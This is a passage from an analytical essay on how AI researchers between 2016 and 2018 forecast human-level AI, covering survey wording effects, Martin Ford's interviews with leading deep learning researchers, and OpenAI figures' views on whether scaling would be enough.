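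Gruetzemacher and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad systems is more informative. Etzioni and the Fellow with the evolution comment both thought that generality was the hard part. If most of the 2018 respondents had believed that generality needed a separate breakthrough, they should have put the single broad system well after the collection of narrow ones. Yet the medians for an even chance of doing 90 percent of tasks were 32.5 and 25 years, and for 99 percent of tasks both were 50 years. Some respondents may have thought that narrow systems could never cover 99 percent of human work, in which case both forecasts would depend on the same breakthrough. Still, the answers give little sign that many respondents expected generality to add decades.

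### Forty years or ninety

The 2016 survey included an experiment with wording. Some respondents, chosen at random, were asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they gave a date for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

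An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans (HLMI), they can also do every job. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI. But the median forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 40 years, while for full automation it was 90. The median for automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years, 10 years longer than for HLMI. For the occupation that respondents considered among the last to be automated, the median was 100 years, longer than for automating all occupations.

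Asking for probabilities instead of years made the gap between HLMI and full automation look even wider. The median chance within twenty years was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation. Asking this way also produced later forecasts. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of HLMI said 40, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30 percent. In Grace and colleagues' regression on individual forecasts, asking for years shortened the expected wait by about 29 percent. They knew of no good reason to trust one form of the question over the other, so they averaged the two to get their headline figure of 45 years for HLMI.

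Perhaps the list of jobs made respondents think of particular obstacles, such as a surgeon's hands, that the phrase "every task" did not. Having just named one of the hardest jobs to automate may also have led them to give a later date in their last answer. The gap can't have come from a difference of opinion about deep learning, because the survey assigned the questions at random and the groups should have held much the same mix of views on methods. A reader who inferred those views from the dates would conclude that one group was fairly relaxed about missing ideas and the other deeply pessimistic.

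Scott Alexander, writing about the survey on the blog Slate Star Codex, thought the gap made it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the date. Individual forecasts also varied widely: some respondents were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, and others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100. Respondents seem to have been unaware of this spread, since more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

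### Extrapolating from progress so far

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a way to avoid asking for a date. People tend to be too optimistic about when a project will finish, so Hanson asked experts how far their own area had come and worked out the date from that. If an area had covered 20 percent of the distance to human-level ability in 10 years, for example, the rest would take another 40 years at the same rate. The 2016 survey used a version of this method when it asked respondents about progress in their own area.

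*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) compared two ways of asking experts about progress in AI, which gave very different answers. Experts asked for a date typically said human-level AI was thirty or forty years away. Those Hanson asked about past progress typically thought their areas had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years, which implies another 180 to 380 years. Grace suggested, among other possible explanations, that researchers might have had reason to expect progress to speed up, or that one or both questions might have been so difficult that the answers meant nothing.

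In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal calculated a median date of 2056 from the answers of 107 respondents in the larger 2016 sample, the same as the median from the direct question about HLMI. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the calculated date depends heavily on when respondents entered the field. Among the eight who had spent at least twenty years in their area, the median was 2162. Hanson's informal survey of about 15 people with similar experience gave 2392.

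These people need not have disagreed about anything. If a field covered 4 percent of the distance to human-level AI in fourteen years, and then another 16 percent in the six years after a good idea, a researcher who was there for all twenty years would have seen progress of 1 percent a year. At that rate, the remaining 80 percent would take 80 years. A colleague who arrived just after the good idea would have seen only the faster progress, which implies another 30 years. Their implied forecasts would be 50 years apart even though they agreed about the field's history and its present state.

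The newcomer's estimate of 30 years depends on progress continuing at the pace set by the last good idea. The survey didn't ask whether that would require more good ideas. Bergal also noted that some subfields important to general intelligence might not exist yet. The calculation would leave these out, because nobody can report progress in an area before anyone works in it.

### From dates to breakthroughs

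Some experts did connect late dates with missing ideas. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects remarks by people who answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. One anonymous respondent thought only machine learning was promising, and that it would mature "after many decades" through methods nobody yet knew. Benjamin Kuipers called "unknown unknowns" the most important factor in judging when HLMI might arrive. He compared them to Gödel's theorem, which had unexpectedly upset the plan to mechanise mathematics.

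A late date is therefore only weak evidence that someone believes breakthroughs are necessary. Suppose half of a group believes this, and 80 percent of them would answer "more than 25 years", compared with 60 percent of the rest. Learning that someone gave this answer would raise the probability that they hold the belief from 50 to 57 percent. The percentages are invented, but the shift stays small as long as people have plenty of other reasons to give a late date.

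In the comments, Argyris Dentsoras listed processing power among the problems still to solve. Tom Dietterich didn't see what incentive anyone would have to build HLMI with broad powers to act. Marios Daoutis thought that research needed better funding and organisation to reach HLMI in the "foreseeable future", which Daoutis put at 50 to 100 years. Daoutis was optimistic, but a reader who saw only that range would probably assume Daoutis was a sceptic.

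The definition of HLMI can also lead to later forecasts for reasons other than missing ideas. By Grace and colleagues' definition, a machine would not count if it outperformed people at everything except plumbing, or if it could do the plumbing but cost more than a plumber. A respondent might think that every necessary idea already existed and still expect robots to be too clumsy or expensive for decades. In a 2016 review of the evidence, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, discussed definitions that depend on the last ability to reach human level, by which time AI may long have surpassed people at most other things.

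Many respondents also had little to base a date on. In the 2016 survey, 6 percent said they had thought very little about when HLMI would arrive, and 27 percent said they had thought about it a little, for which the AI Impacts printout gives the example "It has come up in conversation a few times". Only 39 percent had thought about it a lot or a great deal. Rolf Pfeifer, who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, found it extremely hard to give answers that went beyond "mere guessing".

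An early date is equally poor evidence that a researcher thinks existing methods are enough, because someone who expects to need new ideas may still give an earlier date than someone who doesn't. A researcher might think that AGI needs two more big ideas, that the field has one about every ten years, and that another ten years of engineering will follow. That researcher would forecast AGI in 30 years. A colleague who thinks AGI needs no new ideas, but a billion times more computing power than anyone has, would forecast it in about 60 years if computing power doubles every two years, since the increase takes about 30 doublings.

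A researcher could be optimistic and still think new ideas were needed. Fabio Bonsignorio told Müller and Bostrom that current approaches had "hit critical bottlenecks", but that robotics was already moving to a radically new approach, based on animal intelligence, which would make HLMI possible. Views like his may help explain why Müller and Bostrom found no link between approach and predicted date.

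One of their anonymous respondents saw the problem with asking only for a date, and suggested asking instead for the most probable route to HLMI, with the "major breakthroughs" marked along a time axis. Nobody asked that question in a survey between 2016 and 2018. Ford came closest. He spent most of each interview on what the interviewee thought was missing, and 18 of the interviewees then guessed a date.

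## Martin Ford's 2018 interviews: the deep learning researchers

Martin Ford, who had earlier written a book about automation and unemployment, held his 23 interviews between February and August 2018 and published them that November in *Architects of Intelligence*. Nearly all of them lasted at least an hour. According to the book's introduction, he asked everyone about AI's effect on jobs, its risks, and the path to AGI, including the remaining hurdles.

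### What the interviews can and cannot show

Ford could ask people for their reasons, and they could object to his questions. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought AGI might take 50 or 100 years. A questionnaire would have recorded only that estimate, but LeCun also named the ability he thought machines lacked and explained why existing methods didn't supply it. When Ford asked Geoffrey Hinton when an AI would match a person, Hinton replied that he didn't expect single, general-purpose machines at all. On a survey, he could only have picked a year or left the question blank.

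The drawback is that no two people answered quite the same questions. Ford asked Hinton whether neural networks were the future of AI or a possible dead end. He never asked Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, anything so direct, so the only evidence of Dean's opinion is one answer about hurdles. That question was also leading, because someone asked about hurdles will usually name some.

Ford's prompting affected at least one of the main findings. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, based on a conversation with Ford when the book came out, reports a "remarkable confluence" among the interviewees on unsupervised learning as the most promising next step. But Ford asked Hinton whether unsupervised learning was one of the primary obstacles, and Hinton agreed. In the interview with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Ford pointed out that children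 learn without labelled data. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng both raised the subject unprompted, so the agreement was real, though probably less striking than it looks in print.

The publisher's staff edited the transcripts for clarity, and the interviewees then revised them. The book is therefore a good record of what people were willing to stand by, but a poorer one of how sure they were, because editing and revision tend to remove hesitations and rash remarks first.

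Ford called his choice of interviewees subjective but was confident that most experts would have drawn up a similar list. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States, and seven had worked for Google or its parent company. He divided them very roughly by their attitude to deep learning. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had pioneered it, and Ng, Li, Dean and Demis Hassabis had also advanced neural networks. Ford described the other 16 as generally agnostic or even critical, and said they would call deep learning one tool among several.

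Five of the seven deep learning researchers had ties to Google, which was investing heavily in the technology. That gave them reason to speak well of it, which makes their doubts more credible. But people who run research laboratories rarely say that the research is finished, so some doubt was to be expected.

### Eighteen guesses at a date

Ford also asked everyone he interviewed for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Eighteen people answered and five declined.

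| Year | Number of guesses |
|---|---|
| 2029–2040 | 4 |
| 2041–2067 | 0 |
| 2068–2098 | 7 |
| 2118 | 3 |
| 2168–2200 | 4 |

The mean of the interviewees' guesses is 2099 and the median is 2093. Ford noted that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050. Only one of his interviewees gave a date in that range, 2040.

These figures are less precise than they look. Thirteen of the 18 guesses are an exact multiple of ten years from 2018, which suggests that people were choosing round numbers such as 50 or 100 years. Five others refused to guess, and depending on what they privately expected, the median for the whole group could be anywhere from 2068 to 2118.

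Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, let Ford publish their names with their guesses. Neither is among the seven deep learning researchers. The other 16 guesses are anonymous, so nobody can tell from them whether people who worked on neural networks expected AGI sooner than the rest. LeCun's "50 or 100 years" matches 2068 and 2118, but three people named each of those years, so his guess can't be identified. The reasons people gave in the interviews are more useful than the guesses.

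### Bengio's missing ingredients

Bengio, who ran a large deep learning institute in Montreal, gave the fullest answer. He told Ford that AI was far from human level and that researchers were still trying to find out why. They might simply need more data or computing power, but he and many others thought they were also missing "basic ingredients". When Ford mentioned that automatic image captions were sometimes badly wrong, Bengio blamed both a shortage of training data and a lack of fundamental advances.

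His main example of a missing ingredient was an understanding of cause and effect. With supervised learning, a network learns the statistical patterns in its training data, and those patterns may not hold in a very different situation. People can cope with such situations because they know how one thing leads to another. Someone who has never been in a car accident, for example, can still imagine one and work out what to do.

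Bengio also doubted that a computer could get a good grasp of meaning just by reading large amounts of text. He thought it had to link words to the things they describe, through images, video or the objects a robot handles, which researchers call grounded language learning. He did see text as useful. He had helped to develop language models that represent each word as a set of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings, and he credited this idea with much of the recent progress in language. His doubt was about how deep the resulting understanding could go, and he didn't propose a test that would settle it.

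Ford asked Bengio whether AGI would need a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI, and Bengio said no. He thought researchers would have to solve the problems symbolic AI had worked on, such as reasoning and planning, but he expected them to do it with the building blocks of deep learning. He agreed with Ford's suggestion that everything would be neural networks with different architectures, and added that they would need different ways of training too. He also said programmers would not have to insert common sense piece by piece, because he expected it to emerge from learning.

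A new architecture can contain a good deal of human design. Bengio's example was the attention mechanism, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. He saw it as a way to build in prior knowledge and thought it was central to the success of machine translation. He and the supporters of hybrid systems therefore both wanted to build in some structure, but they disagreed about what kind.

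Bengio said it was impossible to tell how many more breakthroughs human-level AI would take. He borrowed LeCun's comparison of researchers to climbers who can see the other hills behind the one they are climbing only when they near the top. He ruled out human-level AI in the next few years but refused to guess a date, because "we have no clue".

The advances he had in mind may have varied a lot in size. Bengio told Ford that researchers had known about backpropagation since the early 1980s but could not train deeper networks successfully until about 2006. Around 2010 his group found that a small change made the job much easier. The units in earlier networks had usually passed their total input *x* through the sigmoid function,

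1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer. If the weights do nothing to make up for it, the signal is at least a million times weaker after ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Bengio's group replaced the sigmoid with a rectified linear unit, which outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 if it isn't. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal can pass back through many layers without fading.

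This took a single line of mathematics, but Bengio called it a big change. A few more advances of that size might not take long. Getting machines to understand cause and effect seemed likely to take longer. Several laboratories, including Bengio's, were already working on it with agents that act in virtual worlds. He thought this work was going in the right direction but warned that it was not short-term research.

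Bengio had also found that he was not good at predicting progress in his own field. In 2014 his group's image captioning results amazed him, and he said that a year earlier he would have called it impossible to get them so soon.

### Learning by prediction

LeCun agreed with Bengio that the number of obstacles was unknown, but he was more definite about the first. He said machines had to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do in their first months. He called this self-supervised learning and did not expect significant progress until someone worked out how to do it.

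LeCun started from the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. A person can learn to drive in about 15 hours without crashing, but a machine that learned purely by trial and error would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it stopped doing so. The person does better because they already have a mental model of the world and can use it to predict that a car turned towards a cliff will go over the edge. LeCun concluded that most learning consists of building such a model, and that rewards play only a small part.

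A machine could in principle build the model by watching videos, predicting what comes next and comparing its prediction with what happens. LeCun mentioned prediction under uncertainty as one of the technical problems, though he didn't go into it. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre to the left (−1) or one metre to the right (+1), and a network has to predict its position *p* with the smallest average squared error. That error is

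½(*p* + 1)² + ½(*p* − 1)² = *p*² + 1

which is smallest when *p* is 0. The network learns to predict that the ball will stay in the middle, the one place it never goes. With a whole video frame, the equivalent is a blurred average of all the possible futures.

LeCun thought the breakthrough might come in two years and then take another 10 to put into practice, or might not come for 10 or 20 years. He thought there could be other major problems after that, which nobody had yet seen.

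Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, pointed out that when a network has to predict the next word in a text, the text itself contains the right answer, so ordinary supervised learning works without anyone labeling the data. This point could have led to a more optimistic conclusion. Hinton accepted that unsupervised learning in general was a primary obstacle, but this form of it needed no new learning algorithm. The ball problem is also less serious with words, because a network can give each word in its vocabulary a separate probability and doesn't have to average them.

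Neither thought this meant that reading would lead to AGI. LeCun considered language a by-product of intelligence, and pointed out that orangutans have plenty of common sense and no language. He admitted that his colleagues working on language strongly disagreed. Hinton expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while remaining worse at others, with reasoning among the last to improve.

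Of the seven, Hinton was the most hostile to hybrid systems. He compared their supporters to a car maker who admits that electric motors are impressive and then uses one to inject petrol into the engine. He thought that the brain worked through large patterns of neural activity, that AI would work the same way, and that people who wanted deep learning to serve a symbolic reasoning system were clinging to an old belief.

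LeCun was milder. He told Ford that everyone agreed networks needed some built-in structure, and that the argument was about how much. His best-known invention, the convolutional network, is an example, because it applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image. He was happy for researchers to build in more structure as a shortcut, but thought much of it might become unnecessary once machines could learn by observation.

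Hinton was confident in neural networks, but not in all the methods for building and training them. Many people took an interview he gave in late 2017 as a call to abandon backpropagation. He told Ford that he had been talking about the brain, which may well learn in some other way, and that giving up backpropagation in AI "would be crazy". But he also worried that too few people were questioning the basics. He was trying to rethink some of them in his own project, Capsules, which he described as speculative, with only small successes so far. He said the field would get stuck unless young researchers followed their intuitions about radical changes.

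Hinton did not estimate how many such changes AGI would need. Ford asked when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person, and Hinton thought it would probably take between 10 and 100 years.

### How far scale could go

Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, came closest to saying that known methods would be enough. When Ford asked whether reinforcement learning might be sufficient for general intelligence, Hassabis answered that, judging by the brain, it seemed to be "once you scale it up enough".

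He based this on a method called temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After each step it calculates a prediction error,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward it has just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. It then moves *V*(now) a little in the direction of δ. If a chess position turns out to lead to a better one than expected, for example, δ is positive and the program values the first position more highly in future. Hassabis pointed out that dopamine neurons in the brain appear to track the same kind of error. The brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so he reasoned that reinforcement learning must be a viable route to it.

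The argument is weaker than it seems, because even if the brain relies on reinforcement learning, it may also rely on things that no existing program has. Ford objected that a small child seems to learn mostly by watching and playing, without any particular reward. Hassabis replied that the brain may treat new information as a reward in itself, in which case play would be a form of reinforcement learning too. That is plausible, but it stretches the term so far that almost any kind of learning could fit. Reinforcement learning in that broad sense could be enough for human-level AI even if the algorithms of 2018 were not.

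Hassabis himself did not think they were. He said reinforcement learning had to be combined with other things, supervised and unsupervised learning would also be necessary, and many technical problems of scaling were unsolved. When Ford asked about the main hurdles, he named four: learning abstract concepts, transferring knowledge to unfamiliar tasks, understanding language better, and manipulating symbols as older AI systems did, but with the new techniques. He said DeepMind was "a long way" from all of them. The fourth is almost the same as Bengio's plan to solve the problems of symbolic AI with neural networks.

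Dean emphasized computing power more than the others did, and had learned from experience how hard it was to estimate how much was needed. As a student around 1990, he wrote a thesis on training neural networks on many processors at once, and thought that 60 times more speed would be enough to do great things. He told Ford that it turned out to take more like a million times. He had picked the right method but underestimated the computing power needed by a factor of about 17,000, which is 14 doublings, or 28 years if computing power doubles every two years.

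The main hurdle Dean saw in 2018 was that each machine learning system could do only the task it was built for. He wanted a single model that could do hundreds of thousands of things and use what it had learned to pick up the next one from a few examples. This would take very large computers, both to run such a model and to let researchers test different approaches quickly. Someone who thought scaling was enough could give the first reason, while someone still looking for ideas could give the second. Dean described Google's general strategy as solving one important problem and then seeing what the next one was. He didn't say whether he expected any of the solutions to be conceptually new.

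Before Ng founded Google's deep learning team, his student Adam Coates produced a graph showing that deep learning algorithms performed better the more data they trained on. Ng used it to persuade Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to let him build a very large network on the company's computers. Yet Ng told Ford in 2018 that he saw no specific progress towards AGI, apart from faster computers, more data and progress at a very general level. He thought the public had watched AI succeed at particular tasks and wrongly assumed that general intelligence was getting closer at the same rate.

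Ng called the path to AGI very unclear. He thought it would probably require learning from unlabelled data. He also gave a long list of other things deep learning did badly, including reasoning about causes, learning from small datasets and explaining its decisions, and he hoped somebody would invent something better. At his company Landing AI he often combined deep learning with older computer vision tools, because his clients had too little data for deep learning alone. This was a practical choice for the short term, and in the long run he expected a continued shift towards neural networks, trained by algorithms "much better than backpropagation" that did not yet exist.

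Li was the least committed to neural networks. Ford asked her whether deep learning would remain the foundation of AI or whether researchers would eventually discard it. She said that science had always advanced by undoing its earlier work, that AI was still a very young field, and that deep learning was nowhere near the answer to everything. As one example, she described watching on a baby monitor as her two-year-old daughter opened a sleeping bag that Li had modified to keep her from opening it, then climbed out of the crib. Li knew of no AI with that combination of planning, movement and persistence.

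Li wanted algorithms that went beyond supervised learning, and closer work with brain and cognitive scientists. Her laboratory was training robots to learn by imitation. She expected many more breakthroughs in her lifetime but would not predict when, since in her experience they came by chance. None of this required giving up neural networks, and she named no possible replacement.

### Where the seven stood

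None of the seven told Ford that more data and computing power alone would be enough, and none estimated how many breakthroughs remained. Axios reports that few of the full group of 23 expected deep learning alone to reach human-like intelligence. The table uses the three positions introduced at the start: scaling known methods is enough (1), neural networks are the right basis but need new ideas (2), or neural networks must be combined with or replaced by other methods (3). Page numbers refer to *Architects of Intelligence*.

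All seven fit position 2 best, but three of the placements are uncertain. That position is also broad enough to include both LeCun, who was looking for a way to learn from observation, and Ng, who hoped for a replacement for backpropagation.

| Interviewee | Position | What was missing | Breakthroughs expected | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 2 | Grasp of cause and effect, grounded language, reasoning | Impossible to tell | 18–22 |
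| Hinton | 2 | Human-level reasoning, unsupervised learning, perhaps better basic methods | No estimate | 79, 84–88, 92 |
| LeCun | 2 | Learning how the world works by observation | One, then an unknown number | 125–130 |
| Li | 2 (unclear, possibly 3) | Learning beyond labelled examples, ideas from brain science | Many, but no number | 149–153 |
| Hassabis | 2 (unclear, with elements of 1) | Abstract concepts, transfer between tasks, language, symbol manipulation | No estimate | 169–170, 175–176 |
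| Ng | 2 | Learning from unlabelled data, better training algorithms | No estimate | 186–187, 193–194 |
| Dean | 2 (unclear, possibly 1) | One model for many tasks, more computing power | No estimate | 377, 382 |

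## Other interviews and public statements from 2016 to 2018

Ford's book was one project with one interviewer, so it helps to compare its results with what researchers said elsewhere. Dean and Hinton told others much the same thing they told Ford, that neural networks would last but something was missing. Two researchers at OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, made the most optimistic statements about existing methods. They were more open to the possibility that scaling would be enough.

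### Jeff Dean's answer to a direct question

In a 2017 episode of the podcast *Voices in AI*, the host Byron Reese, chief executive of the technology publisher Gigaom, suggested that Dean seemed to see AGI as an evolution of current work and asked whether he agreed. Ford had never asked Dean this outright. Dean agreed in part. He thought some current research would be part of the solution, but there was also a "huge set of things that we don't know how to solve yet", including some that nobody yet knew were needed.

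Dean therefore probably didn't think scaling known methods was enough, a question his interview with Ford had left open. The answer doesn't show whether he expected the missing parts to be neural networks too, since a supporter of hybrid systems could also call current work part of the solution.

Another of Dean's answers supports this reading. When Reese asked whether AGI might come out of Google, Dean said there were enough unknowns that it could come from anywhere. If he had thought that only computing power was missing, he would have had good reason to expect AGI from a company with enormous computers.

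Dean also guessed, with large error bars, that systems with "pretty broad kinds of intelligence" might exist in 20 or 30 years. He thought computers were still a few orders of magnitude short of a single human brain, and perhaps at the level of a newt. If "a few" means three, closing the gap would take 20 years with computing power doubling every two years, so from those two figures alone, a reader could easily conclude that Dean was extrapolating from hardware.

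The main obstacle Dean described to Reese, and later to Ford, was the lack of a single system for many tasks. The problem was partly one of scale and partly one of ideas. Researchers had transferred learning between a few tasks and now had to do it with perhaps a million, which sounds like scaling. But a human expert still had to decide how to approach each new task, and Dean wanted systems that could work this out for themselves. He called this "learning to learn" and described it as an emerging research area.

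In November 2016, Fortune (2016) asked Dean an open question about the challenges of pushing AI forward. He named unsupervised learning, which he said was not as well solved as supervised learning. He raised the topic himself, so his answer is further evidence that the agreement Ford found on this point was real.

### Hinton on starting again

Hinton's most widely quoted statement from these years is harder to interpret. In September 2017 he spoke to Steve LeVine, a reporter for Axios, on the sidelines of an AI conference in Toronto. According to the opening of the article, which Briggs reprinted in *What Neural Nets Really Are*, Hinton said that the field should abandon backpropagation and find a new path to AI. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of the method and added, "My view is throw it all away and start again."

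According to an extract in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), Hinton thought major progress would probably require entirely new methods. He said the future depended on some graduate student who was deeply suspicious of everything Hinton had said. Other scientists at the conference disagreed with him about backpropagation and told Axios that it still had a core role in AI's future.

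Hinton later told Ford that he had been talking about the brain. That doesn't fit LeVine's account very well, because the sentence about new methods is about progress in AI. But that sentence is LeVine's paraphrase, and the remark about throwing everything away could refer to almost anything. A month after LeVine's account appeared, WPI, a university in Massachusetts, described Hinton as doubting both that backpropagation worked enough like the brain and that it could keep advancing the technology. Someone could easily hold the first doubt without the second.

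Hinton probably wanted researchers to look for radically different methods without giving up backpropagation in the meantime. He told both LeVine and Ford that progress depended on young people who distrusted the basics. He was not rejecting neural networks, and was working on a new kind, based on capsules, at the time. In November 2017 he told the New York Times that this work might matter as much as his earlier discoveries. "History is going to repeat itself," he said, and then added, "I think." The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) reprinted both remarks.

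Hinton and two colleagues published their paper on backpropagation in 1986. MIT Technology Review called it peculiar that the key ideas of deep learning were so old, and quoted the Princeton psychologist Jon Cohen as saying that "literally everything" in the field was based on backpropagation.

The method's age could mean that the field had relied on one good idea for thirty years and would need another when the gains ran out, or that the idea had been good enough all along and computers had taken decades to become powerful enough for it. Dean gave Reese a version of the second explanation. He said that many of the algorithms in use were 20 or 25 years old and had shown promise on very small problems, but nobody then had the computing power to make them work on large ones. He added that researchers had since improved them with new techniques. If a lack of computing power had held back a good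 method once, it might be doing so again.

### The possibility that scaling was enough

In the summer of 2017, Dario Amodei, who worked mainly on AI safety at OpenAI, told the blogger Jeff Kaufman that AGI might take a long time, perhaps because it needed many breakthroughs or far more computing power, but that it might also come soon. Kaufman's summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017), says this could be because AGI needed only "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling". Kaufman was looking into the risks of superintelligence and had wondered why safety research needed support from altruists when companies also wanted reliable systems. Part of the answer was that the work was more urgent if AGI was close.

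This was a scenario, not a forecast, and the wording is Kaufman's. It also includes "extensions", which could cover many modest new ideas. Still, the scenario shows that at least one researcher at a leading laboratory was willing to plan for a future in which AGI needed no major breakthrough. The need for more computing power also appears among the reasons AGI might be late.

Later that month, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published an interview with Amodei, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). Wiblin, the organisation's research director, asked whether machine learning was the only approach to AI or whether there were other paradigms people might study. Amodei replied that statistical systems had "pretty decisively won" against systems built from rules.

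Amodei's argument started from perception. Input from a camera or microphone is fuzzy, and no list of rules captures every way a face can look. A system that deals with the world therefore has to begin with statistics, and the concepts it forms will be fuzzy too. Any logical reasoning has to happen in a layer above. Amodei thought people did mathematics and physics this way, with neural networks at the bottom and symbolic reasoning on top. He mentioned work by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which a neural network chose which known results to use in the next step of a proof.

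The argument is strong against systems made only of rules, but few people still defended those. It doesn't show that existing networks would learn to reason if they were larger. Amodei called the likely result a hybrid, though he expected people to regard it as part of machine learning. He also accepted that the final systems might differ enough from current ones to make his safety research irrelevant. He was confident that neural networks would be the foundation, but much less committed to a view of what else AGI would need.

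Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, gave the keynote speech at the AI Frontiers Conference in November 2018. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he told the audience that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility".

Sutskever argued mainly from deep learning's record of overcoming barriers that people had considered insurmountable. The error rate on a standard image recognition test had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016. The best score for translation from English to French, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, had risen from 37 to 45 in four years. Networks could also generate convincing pictures and beat professionals at some games. Over six years, the computing power used to train the largest networks had grown more than 300,000-fold. Researchers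 were still working on unsupervised learning, robustness, reasoning and abstraction, and he did not guarantee that they would succeed soon.

Machines' inability to reason was a weak objection to near-term AGI. A few years earlier they couldn't reliably recognise a dog, and some researchers had expected that to take much longer too. A critic who wanted to rule out near-term AGI would have had to explain why reasoning was a different sort of problem that bigger networks could not solve. Marcus tried to do this, and wrote that deep learning should be seen "simply as one tool among many".

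On the other hand, Sutskever's examples were all barriers that researchers had overcome, so they give little evidence of how many others remained despite the same effort. They also don't separate the contribution of computing power from that of new ideas. The convincing pictures came from generative adversarial networks, a method invented only in 2014, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. His examples were a good reason to expect more surprises from deep learning, but a weaker reason to think that the methods of 2018 would be enough for human-level AI.

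A "serious possibility" can also have quite a low probability. Sutskever wanted researchers to start preparing for dangers such as badly specified goals and malicious use, which would make sense even if near-term AGI was unlikely. Synced's report quotes Vincent Müller, of the Müller and Bostrom survey, as saying that a 3 percent chance would justify research when the stakes are so high.

Sutskever gave a fuller account in 2019, just outside the period and after OpenAI had released GPT-2, a large language model. In *Episode 85* of Reese's Gigaom podcast, Reese asked him whether AGI might have nothing to do with neural networks. Sutskever thought this very unlikely because the same learning algorithm worked for vision, speech, games and language, which suggested to him that it was deeply general. He also thought that learning methods had lost out to symbolic AI in the 1950s because computers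 were too small to learn anything interesting, and that slight variants of the old ideas now worked because computers were faster.

Sutskever stressed that "important missing pieces exist", though his argument sounds like a case for scaling. He agreed with Reese that people had an important capability that AI systems lacked and researchers didn't yet know how to reproduce. He expected the solution to look simple once somebody found it. Like Bengio and LeCun, he wanted new ideas within deep learning, at least in 2019, though he seems to have expected easier progress than they did.

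Neither of the OpenAI researchers said that known methods would definitely be enough, and their views shouldn't count as two independent opinions. OpenAI had about 55 staff in mid-2017, and Amodei told Wiblin that a large fraction of them thought in terms of eventually building AGI. He also said that OpenAI and DeepMind had similar views about how AI works. Of the seven deep learning researchers in Ford's book, DeepMind's Hassabis had come closest to endorsing scale. People who doubt that AGI is within reach are less likely to join a laboratory that is trying to build it. But researchers at these two laboratories also ran some of the largest experiments in the field, so they may have had better evidence than most of what scale could do.

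### Why confident people are easier to find

A researcher who has no idea whether deep learning will lead to AGI is unlikely to give a keynote speech about it. Suppose 10 percent of researchers are sure that scaling is enough, 10 percent are sure that deep learning is a dead end, and 80 percent don't know. If the confident ones are five times as likely to speak publicly on the subject, they will make up

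(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 56 percent

of the people a reader comes across, although they are only a fifth of the field. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

Editors and readers then made researchers' views seem more extreme. Sutskever offered no guarantee, but the headline on Synced's report was about short-term AGI. Hinton's "throw it all away" reached far more people than his later clarification could have. Memorable remarks also spread more easily than careful ones. O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism* complains that neither side in the debate about AI had data and that both relied on metaphor and wild extrapolation, but it then quotes Etzioni's remark that his six-year-old was a lot smarter than AlphaGo because the child could cross the street, "more or less".

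Speakers on both sides also had work to promote. OpenAI had raised money to prepare for AGI, a cause that is more attractive if AGI might be near. Hinton, who said the field needed new methods, was developing one. People usually work on what they believe in, so these interests are no reason to dismiss what they said, but researchers with nothing at stake had less reason to speak up.

Reese's podcast also had a selection problem. Gigaom's *About Voices in AI Podcast* promised listeners everything from "beaming techno-optimism to dark dystopian despair", a description that emphasised the extremes. The early guests listed by Voices in AI include Dean, Bengio and Etzioni, but also science fiction writers, designers and Ford himself. Reese also took a side, saying in a short Gigaom broadcast that opinion was mixed on whether the techniques of narrow AI would lead to general intelligence, but that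 he thought they would not. His scepticism may have been useful with Sutskever, who named the missing pieces in reply to a question that expressed doubt.

Panels of experts might have given a more balanced picture, because their members have to agree on a text, but the two best-known panel reports of these years had other purposes. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, addressed the recommendations in its *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* to the leaders of the Department of Defense. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) noted that JASON distinguished AI from AGI, but JASON's assignment was to review the state of research and its possible military uses.

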